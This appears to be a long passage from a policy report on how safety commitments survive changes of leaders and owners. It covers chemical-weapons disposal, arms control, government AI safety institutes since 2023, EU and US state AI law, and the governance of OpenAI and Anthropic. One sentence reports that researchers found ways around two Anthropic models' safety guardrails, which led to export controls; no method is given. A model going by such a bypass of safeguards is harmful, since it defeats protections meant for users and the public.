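The last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, were late partly because of local opposition. The Army planned to burn the weapons, and residents feared toxic smoke. Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker in Kentucky, organised opponents around the country. In 1992 Congress provided for citizens' advisory commissions, each with nine members appointed by the state's governor, seven of them from the affected area. In 1996 it told the Pentagon to set up a separate programme to test alternatives to incineration. Both sites eventually used chemical neutralisation for most of their weapons.

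The communities near these sites also helped keep the projects going. In 2005 the Pentagon, under a Republican administration, tried to put both projects on hold because costs were rising. This would have hollowed out the commitment by leaving the weapons in their bunkers while the law still required their destruction. Mitch McConnell, a senior Republican senator from Kentucky, and colleagues from Colorado got Congress to order the department to spend the money. The Pentagon's attempt failed because people who lived near the weapons had an organised and well-placed defender.

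Cancelling the programme would also have saved less than it seemed. A 1994 law barred the Army from moving chemical weapons across state lines, so it could not collect them at one site. Without a plant to destroy them, it would have had to guard ageing and sometimes leaking munitions indefinitely. In the earlier inequality, this means that *G*, a successor's gain from ending the programme, was small.

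The cost rose from an early estimate of about $1.7 billion to around $40 billion, only partly because of inflation. New safety rules, separate plants at each site, technical failures and the search for alternatives also raised the cost. People in Colorado and Kentucky lived beside the weapons for eleven years after the sites with incinerators had finished, as critics of the citizens' campaign can fairly point out. Funding disputes and engineering problems also caused delays, so nobody can say how many of those years the campaign added.

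The programme had an advantage over AI testing because its task was finite. The Army started with a fixed number of weapons, anyone could see how many were left, and each president inherited a smaller job than the last. A body that tests AI models gets new ones to test every few months, so its work has no end point.

A similar programme for plutonium did not survive, even though its stockpile was also fixed. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The United States began building a plant in South Carolina to turn its share into reactor fuel. Costs rose by billions of dollars, Obama tried to stop the project, and Trump's administration cancelled it in 2018 despite protests from the state's senators. Russia had already suspended the agreement in 2016. The US government had a cheaper way to dispose of the plutonium, by diluting and burying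 it, but had no such alternative for the chemical weapons.

### Nunn–Lugar and the weapons laboratories

The United States also paid to destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union. As the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Senate approved the measure by 86 votes to 8.

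At first Congress provided no new money, so Pentagon officials had to take it from other defence programmes, and they spent little. After the programme got its own budget line in the 1994 financial year, it typically received $300 million to $500 million a year. By 2013 it had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 submarines. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory, and helped Russia to build a plant for destroying chemical weapons. These totals overstate the programme's effect, because the START treaty already required Russia to make large cuts. American funding sped up the work and allowed Americans to observe it.

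Some members of Congress opposed the Nunn-Lugar programme because it subsidised a country that was still building new weapons. The law required the president to certify each year that Russia was committed to arms control. In 2002 the Bush administration would not do so, and new projects stalled. Congress then allowed the president to waive the condition. Having sponsors from both parties probably helped the programme through such disputes, and it continued for sixteen years after Nunn left the Senate.

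The programme ended in Russia for reasons that had little to do with turnover in either country. Putin's government renewed the underlying agreement in 2006 but refused to renew it in 2012. By then Russia could afford to pay for the work itself, and it disliked the access Americans had to its military sites and the terms that protected Americans from liability. The agreement lapsed in June 2013. A narrower one replaced it, but Russia ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea. The programme has continued in other countries.

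Scientists had started a parallel effort. In February 1992 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories visited their counterparts in Russia's closed nuclear cities. The laboratories began with joint physics experiments, and from 1994 they worked together on fences, detectors and accounting systems to stop anyone from stealing plutonium or enriched uranium. They signed contracts directly with each other, which was much quicker than negotiating between governments. The US Energy Department's funding for this security work grew from about $2 million in 1994 to more than $100 million a year by the end of the decade.

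Personal trust made the work possible but could not keep it going once governments opposed it. A smaller exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began in 1994 but ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing US nuclear secrets. Scientists on both sides still had reasons to cooperate, but they could not visit each other's laboratories without permission.

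### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Incoming presidents inherited the four agreements in the table fifteen times in total and kept them eleven times, a survival rate of 73 per cent per turnover. Adding the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which all ten incoming presidents since 1970 have kept, raises the rate to 84 per cent. A commitment would have about an 8 per cent chance of surviving eight turnovers at the lower rate and about 25 per cent at the higher one, so adding a single agreement triples the estimate.

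Neither figure is very reliable, because famous treaties are a small and unusual sample. The thousands of agreements Nyarko studied are more representative, but his data don't show why each one ended.

Koremenos's point that an agreement may last because it requires little also applies to the arms control agreements that survived, since restraint may continue simply because both sides want it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this explains most compliance with treaties.

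Some arms control commitments have lasted without legal force. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan campaigned against it as "fatally flawed" and had no legal duty to obey it as president. Yet he kept the United States within its main limits for almost six years, until November 1986, partly because the Soviet Union was in a better position to expand its arsenal quickly. The United States also stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and did not resume them for more than thirty years, although the only treaty it had signed banning all such tests was not in force.

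The INF Treaty is harder to explain in this way, because the superpowers gave up whole classes of missiles they had only recently deployed. Verification can also change what countries want, since a country may prefer restraint only if it can check that its rival is doing the same.

The expiry of New START may show how much the treaty restrained the United States and Russia. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. It estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded every missile and bomber to capacity. If deployed forces stay near 1,550 warheads for years, the limit probably restrained them less than its supporters believed. Rapid growth would suggest the opposite, although China's build-up could also cause it. Without inspections or data exchanges, each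 government will have to judge the other's numbers mainly from satellites and other intelligence.

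## Government AI safety institutions since 2023

In 2023, governments began setting up their own bodies to check advanced AI systems, and most did so by announcement, without a treaty or statute. These bodies have therefore depended on each new government finding a use for them.

### The US centre under two presidents

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share their safety test results. His administration announced the AI Safety Institute two days later. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirement after less than fifteen months. The institute continued after the revocation because the order had not created it.

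The institute outlasted the legally binding reporting duty, even though no statute established it. The duty had opponents who gained as soon as it ended. The institute cost little, and the Commerce Department could give it other work, as it did in June 2025 when it turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Observers disagreed about how much that changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, approved of the centre's focus on security flaws and model testing, and said the remaining question was whether Congress would give it enough money and authority. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic". The centre's priorities the following spring support Stanciuc's view. In March, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which houses the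 centre, listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two are clearly about safety or security.

The centre's leadership then changed repeatedly under a single president. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that at about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to help manage the centre. Chris Fall took over as director and resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

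In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That may be true, but the move also puts the people who test AI models closer to the people who promote the industry.

The centre's latest name came from President Trump. At the end of September he promised to officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), and within two weeks the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

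### Whether the centre has survived

Under Lewis's rule, an agency that still operates counts as terminated only if its name, location and functions have all changed, so the centre counts as having survived each change.

| Step | Name | Location | Functions | Result under Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order, January 2025 | Same | Same | Same | Alive |
| The institute becomes CAISI, June 2025 | New | Same | Partly new | Alive |
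| Directors leave, April and July 2026 | Same | Same | Same | Alive |
| CAISI becomes CAISSI, by October 2026 | New | Same | Same | Alive |
| Senior staff report to the White House, autumn 2026 | Same | Same on paper | Same on paper | Alive |

The functions column is based on the centre's official description. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

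If the administration moved the whole centre to the White House, all three features would have changed since 2023. The centre could then count as dead under Lewis's rule, even if it tested more models than before. But the loss of two directors in four months does not count under the rule.

The centre's output is a better guide, and it is mixed. In 2026 the centre evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart, according to NIST. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, evaluate AI products before agencies use them. That agreement matters for durability because it gives another agency a practical reason to want the centre's results.

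But the centre stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, ABC News reported. The centre continued to issue guidance, including advice in October, with the National Security Agency, on how to prepare for AI incidents. In November it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on draft methods for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks they could not manage alone (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

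So the centre still does technical work, and calling it "abolished in all but name" would be wrong. But it has partly lost the public side of its original job. Companies can use its guidance to test their models, but outsiders need published evaluations to learn what the tests found, and a government or a company might prefer to keep those findings quiet. The centre may still be sending its findings to officials. If so, the testing continues, but outsiders have no way to judge it.

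### Early access and export controls

The government's power over AI companies grew while the centre was losing its leaders. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for companies to work with federal agencies on national security assessments of their most advanced models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it.

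Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Anthropic had to withdraw the models, its two most advanced, until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

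The government acted within days, using an export control law that Congress had passed years earlier for other purposes. Someone who wants strict control of dangerous models might see this as progress, but the law allows officials to act without requiring them to. The next Commerce secretary could use the same power against a different company, use it for a worse reason, or never use it. A commitment would need a stated test for when the government steps in, and by early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information.

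Biden's reporting requirement had a public threshold that applied to every company, but it rested on an executive order that a later president could quickly revoke.

### The bill to put the centre into law

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the "up to $10 million" that Congress appropriated for 2026, Roll Call reported.

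Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

Even if the bill passed, it would only authorise the spending. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less than $20 million, or nothing. Lewis estimates that agencies with a statute ended at about half the rate of those without one. But the centre's problems in 2026 were dismissals, informal reporting lines and missing publications, not attempts to abolish it. A statute prevents such problems only if it has specific rules against them.

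The bill had not become law by early December. If both houses have not passed it by 3 January 2027, it dies and its supporters will have to start again in the new Congress. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement and a president still opposed to regulation. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections changes who sets the agenda, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

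The vote was nevertheless unanimous. Republicans on the committee voted to make permanent an institute that had begun as a Democratic president's project, after a Republican administration had remade it. The renaming may have made that possible. If so, the centre lost part of its purpose but gained support from the party that might have closed it, much as the space station gained a new purpose under Bill Clinton.

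### The British institute

Britain's institute had an easier start. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up an expert taskforce with £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. It also promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The promise was not binding, but it set a benchmark for judging the next government's funding.

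Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on freedom of speech, and they added a team on criminal uses of AI.

Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes, but the British institute's work changed less. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, a goal very close to the original idea of AI safety. The institute came under a new prime minister in 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer.

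| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Names since November 2023 | Three | Two |
| Changes of governing party | One | One |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Statute of its own | No | No |

The British budget in the table is calculated from ABC News' statement that the US centre receives about an eighth as much as the British institute. Legal form cannot explain the difference in their budgets, because neither body has a basis in statute. Labour promised in 2024 to give the institute one but had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

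Money and size probably helped. Ministers would miss an institute with a hundred specialists, and companies want to work with it. But the simplest explanation is that no British government has wanted to get rid of it. Like the Climate Change Act before 2025, it has outlasted changes of leader without facing a hostile one. It has survived with bipartisan support, so we can't tell from its record what would happen if it lost that support.

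South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which led to his removal from office. The institute continued under Lee Jae-myung, who came from the opposing party. A statute passed in December 2024, effective January 2026, says the science minister "may" operate such an institute. That wording protects the institute against a legal challenge, but a minister could still decide not to run it.

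### The network and the summits

In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The Biden administration hosted the first meeting in San Francisco after Trump had won the election. It was a late attempt to tie an American institute to foreign partners, as the 1988 agreements had tied the space station to Canada, Europe and Japan.

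The network survived, and the US remained a member. The network dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. It has since published a list of key practices and open questions in testing under that name. The change may be the best available outcome for a technical body with a sceptical member, because the US centre can take part without having to defend the word "safety", which its own government had removed from the centre's name. But the network does little to protect its members from closure. A country that closed its institute would lose access to shared methods, but it would not break any agreement or leave other members unable to continue their work.

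The summits that produced these institutes have moved further from their original focus than the institutes have. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, led to the network of institutes.

France hosted the February 2025 summit, which it called the "AI Action Summit". About 60 countries signed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. The summits change hosts by design, and each host chose a new theme. With no secretariat or founding treaty, nobody was in a position to object.

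The scientific report on AI risks that governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit has kept its purpose. Full editions, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report had a named chair, a fixed task and experts from about 30 countries, and it did not require governments to agree on any policy. The nuclear test monitoring network in Vienna has lasted on similar terms.

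In November 2026 Emmanuel Macron sought support for a stronger agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron has to leave office in May 2027, so the Call's host country will change leaders within about six months of the signing.

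### Statutes in Europe and Canada

The European Union went furthest in writing its promises into law. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. The strictest rules for ordinary uses of AI apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Those rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

They did not arrive. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

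| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment postponed part of the Act without repealing it. Supporters of the delay had a practical argument, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in force. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

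The delay looks more like the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described than a result of turnover. Ursula von der Leyen headed the European Commission both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the postponement in November 2025, although the coalition around her was different because Parliament had moved to the right after the 2024 elections and several national governments had changed. The deadline was easy to set when it was distant, but as it approached, companies were unprepared and the standards were missing, so enforcing it looked worse than postponing it. Companies now have some reason to expect another delay in 2027.

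Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill introduced in 2022, lapsed without being voted down in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. The next government, led by his own party, did not bring it back. The Canadian AI safety institute had no statute and had been announced only two months before the bill lapsed, but it continued under the new prime minister.

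### State laws and federal pre-emption

American states have regulated some of what Congress has not. The number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to 131 by 2024. Two later laws matter most for advanced models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

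Only Congress or the courts can displace a state law; a president cannot do so directly. In May 2025 the House included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in the budget bill that cut the clean energy tax credits, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. Such pressure may discourage other states from legislating, but it does not repeal existing laws.

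In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would write existing federal programmes, including the AI centre, into law in exchange for blocking many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

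The trade deserves some suspicion because, depending on which state laws it covered, the draft could suspend duties that companies must obey now in exchange for a federal office whose budget Congress can cut every year. But the pause would end automatically after three years, and a single national rule might attract more industry support than differing state laws. Congress had not enacted any general pre-emption of state AI laws by autumn 2026.

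Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed California's AI safety law, has reached his term limit and leaves office in January 2027. His successor can't repeal the law alone but will influence how strictly the state enforces it.

### Does legal form decide how long a protection lasts?

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues conclude in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (November 2026) that the form of an instrument "decides how long a protection lasts". They distinguish rules that let a government see which AI systems it uses from rules that let an affected person challenge a decision. In their account, protections of the second kind are quick to create but easy to revoke if they rest on an executive policy, and slow to create but durable if they rest on a statute.

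The claim comes from a short discussion of American, European and Canadian examples. The study's main evidence, interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council and a reading of 49 documents from 19 states, is about a different subject, and the study did not measure lifespans. The examples can still serve as a rough test of the claim, along with a few other cases from the same countries.

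| Protection | Legal form | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of the AI systems US agencies use | Executive order of 2020, then a statute of 2022 | Kept by Biden and by Trump |
| Notice and opt-out for people affected by those systems | White House memorandum, 2024 | Removed in April 2025 |
| Human oversight and appeal | The same memorandum | Kept in April 2025 |
| Canadian rules on automated government decisions | Cabinet committee directive, 2019 | Still in force |
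| EU duties for high-risk systems | EU regulation, 2024 | Postponed before they began |
| Colorado's AI Act | State statute, 2024 | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |

The American memorandum does not fit the theory well. Its requirements for notice, opt-out, oversight and appeal had the same legal form and came under the same successor administration, but only two of the four survived. So something other than legal form separated them, perhaps cost or how much each one interfered with the agencies' work. Gaikwad and colleagues treat the lists of AI systems as an executive measure that lasted across administrations, but Congress had put the requirement into law in 2022, so the lists fit the theory better than they suggest.

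The EU and Colorado are harder to explain away because both had statutes, yet the protections did not reach the people they were meant for by the date set in law. The EU law is intact, and sixteen months is a short delay in the life of a statute. But the high-risk rules gave no help to a job applicant whom a faulty system rejected in September 2026.

The form of a rule seems to determine how many people must agree to weaken it and how long that takes. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with a signature. Postponing the European duties took eight months, a proposal from the Commission, and votes in Parliament and among the member states. Opponents had time to argue, and the final law included fixed new dates.

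Statutes may also be most vulnerable before they take effect. Once a rule is in force, inspectors, compliance staff and people who have used it might defend it. If it is still two years away, only the companies preparing for it might do so, and those that have prepared least have the most to gain from delay. If that is right, New York's law should be safer once it takes effect in January 2027, and the European duties will be most vulnerable again in the months before December 2027.

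## AI companies' safety commitments under new leaders and owners

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company had made the promise in 2023 under the same chief executive, Dario Amodei. Most of the promises that AI companies have weakened were likewise weakened under the chief executive who made them. The leading developers have rarely changed chief executives since 2023, so their record is better evidence of how competition affects safety promises than of how new chief executives treat them.

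### Who can change a company's promise

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee of directors that can halt the release of a model. A board resolution gave the committee its authority in September 2024, and a contract and an agreement with California now reinforce it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Form | Who has to agree to a change | Example |
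|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Management or the board, under the company's own rules | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Board resolution | A majority of whoever sits on the board at the time | The 2024 resolution on OpenAI's safety committee |
| Charter | Board and shareholders, plus any class of shares with a veto | OpenAI's mission clause, over which its nonprofit has a veto |
| Contract | Every party to it | OpenAI's agreement with California |
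| Duty in law | The legislature | A public benefit corporation's duty to weigh its mission against profit |

California now requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, but they can still publish weaker ones.

Legal duties are the hardest to change, though they can be vague. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure that purpose. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance, not the people the purpose is meant to benefit.

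### The OpenAI board dispute

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

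The board had full legal power to replace Altman, but it couldn't make the staff work for anyone else. Altman stayed, and board members left instead. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so the dispute didn't test a safety rule. It did show that a board's formal control means little if employees and investors can credibly threaten to leave.

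### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, on keeping future AI systems under human control. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team that would use it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

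Altman ran the company throughout, so a change of chief executive can't explain the broken promise. But the board had changed, and Sutskever had lost influence after voting to dismiss Altman.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company acquired more, because it was fixed at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 1 per cent of the total by July 2026. OpenAI published no record of how much of the promised computing power it provided, so outsiders had no way to check.

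### The restructuring and the attorneys general

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return. The company first proposed removing the business from the nonprofit's control. Under Delaware law, the state attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares.

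The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the department's conditions for not objecting to the recapitalization. Only the foundation may appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, which is stricter than the balance the law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation. The safety committee stays inside the foundation and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

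California's agreement adds regular meetings with the attorney general's office and 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

The protections still have gaps. The foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and the agreement lets the foundation's own board decide whether to give them up. The 21 days give the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. Under the agreement, the safety committee keeps its power to halt releases, yet the agreement also provides for notice of "material changes" to the committee's authority. Both attorneys general are elected, so their successors will have to decide whether enforcement is worth the effort.

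Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but that it was hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stayed off the company's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

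Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had achieved. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had fought the plan, counted 20 concessions and judged the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission. The safety committee has formal power, but Altman or someone he designates makes the day-to-day decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

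### Musk's lawsuit and three dismissals

Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a money-making business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and he asked the court to remove Altman and dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

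Musk said he would appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The jury had answered only questions about the time limit for suing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's founding promises bind its present leaders, but it showed how little a donor can rely on a lawsuit brought years later. The attorneys general, by contrast, got their concessions before the restructuring took effect, when OpenAI still needed them not to object.

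In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

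Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the researchers are right, the dismissals weakened OpenAI's safety commitments even though its published policy stayed the same, because outside evaluators depend on what staff are willing to tell them. The three researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

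### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect most of its directors, now four of seven. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock, and the number of directors it could elect rose in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

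But the trust has not always used its power to appoint a majority of the board. One of its directors resigned in May 2026 and the seat was still vacant in October, which left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive broke ties under the company's charter at that time, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

Shareholders could also override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This rule protects investors if the trustees behave badly, but it would also let investors remove the trustees' powers when the trustees' judgement costs investors money. As of early October 2026, the trust agreement was not public.

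Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for that sale describes a new share that gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

The company also gained a check on the trust. The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, one of whom is called the "designated" director. If the trust picks this director or removes them without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. If the committee and the employees both oppose the trust, it can freely choose only three directors. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes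 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If each founder has a 5 per cent chance of leaving that company in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three remain is about 90 per cent after ten years and 49 per cent after twenty. Once the share disappears, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would stop a buyer from replacing the whole board at one annual meeting, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

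These rules protect Anthropic well against a hostile buyer and the departure of any one founder, but do much less to stop the founders from changing a promise.

Letting trustees choose their successors also doesn't guarantee that later trustees will resemble the first ones. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained by October 2026. Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation, had left. The newer trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

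### The changes to Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each level, and required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not provide the safeguards in time. Any revision needed the board's approval after consultation with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

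The first big rewrite, in October 2024, kept that structure. A smaller change in May 2025 narrowed the security standard for the next level so that it no longer required protection against some employees who might try to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic may have concluded that the original standard was unrealistic, but the timing makes it hard to rule out that the company changed the standard to fit the release.

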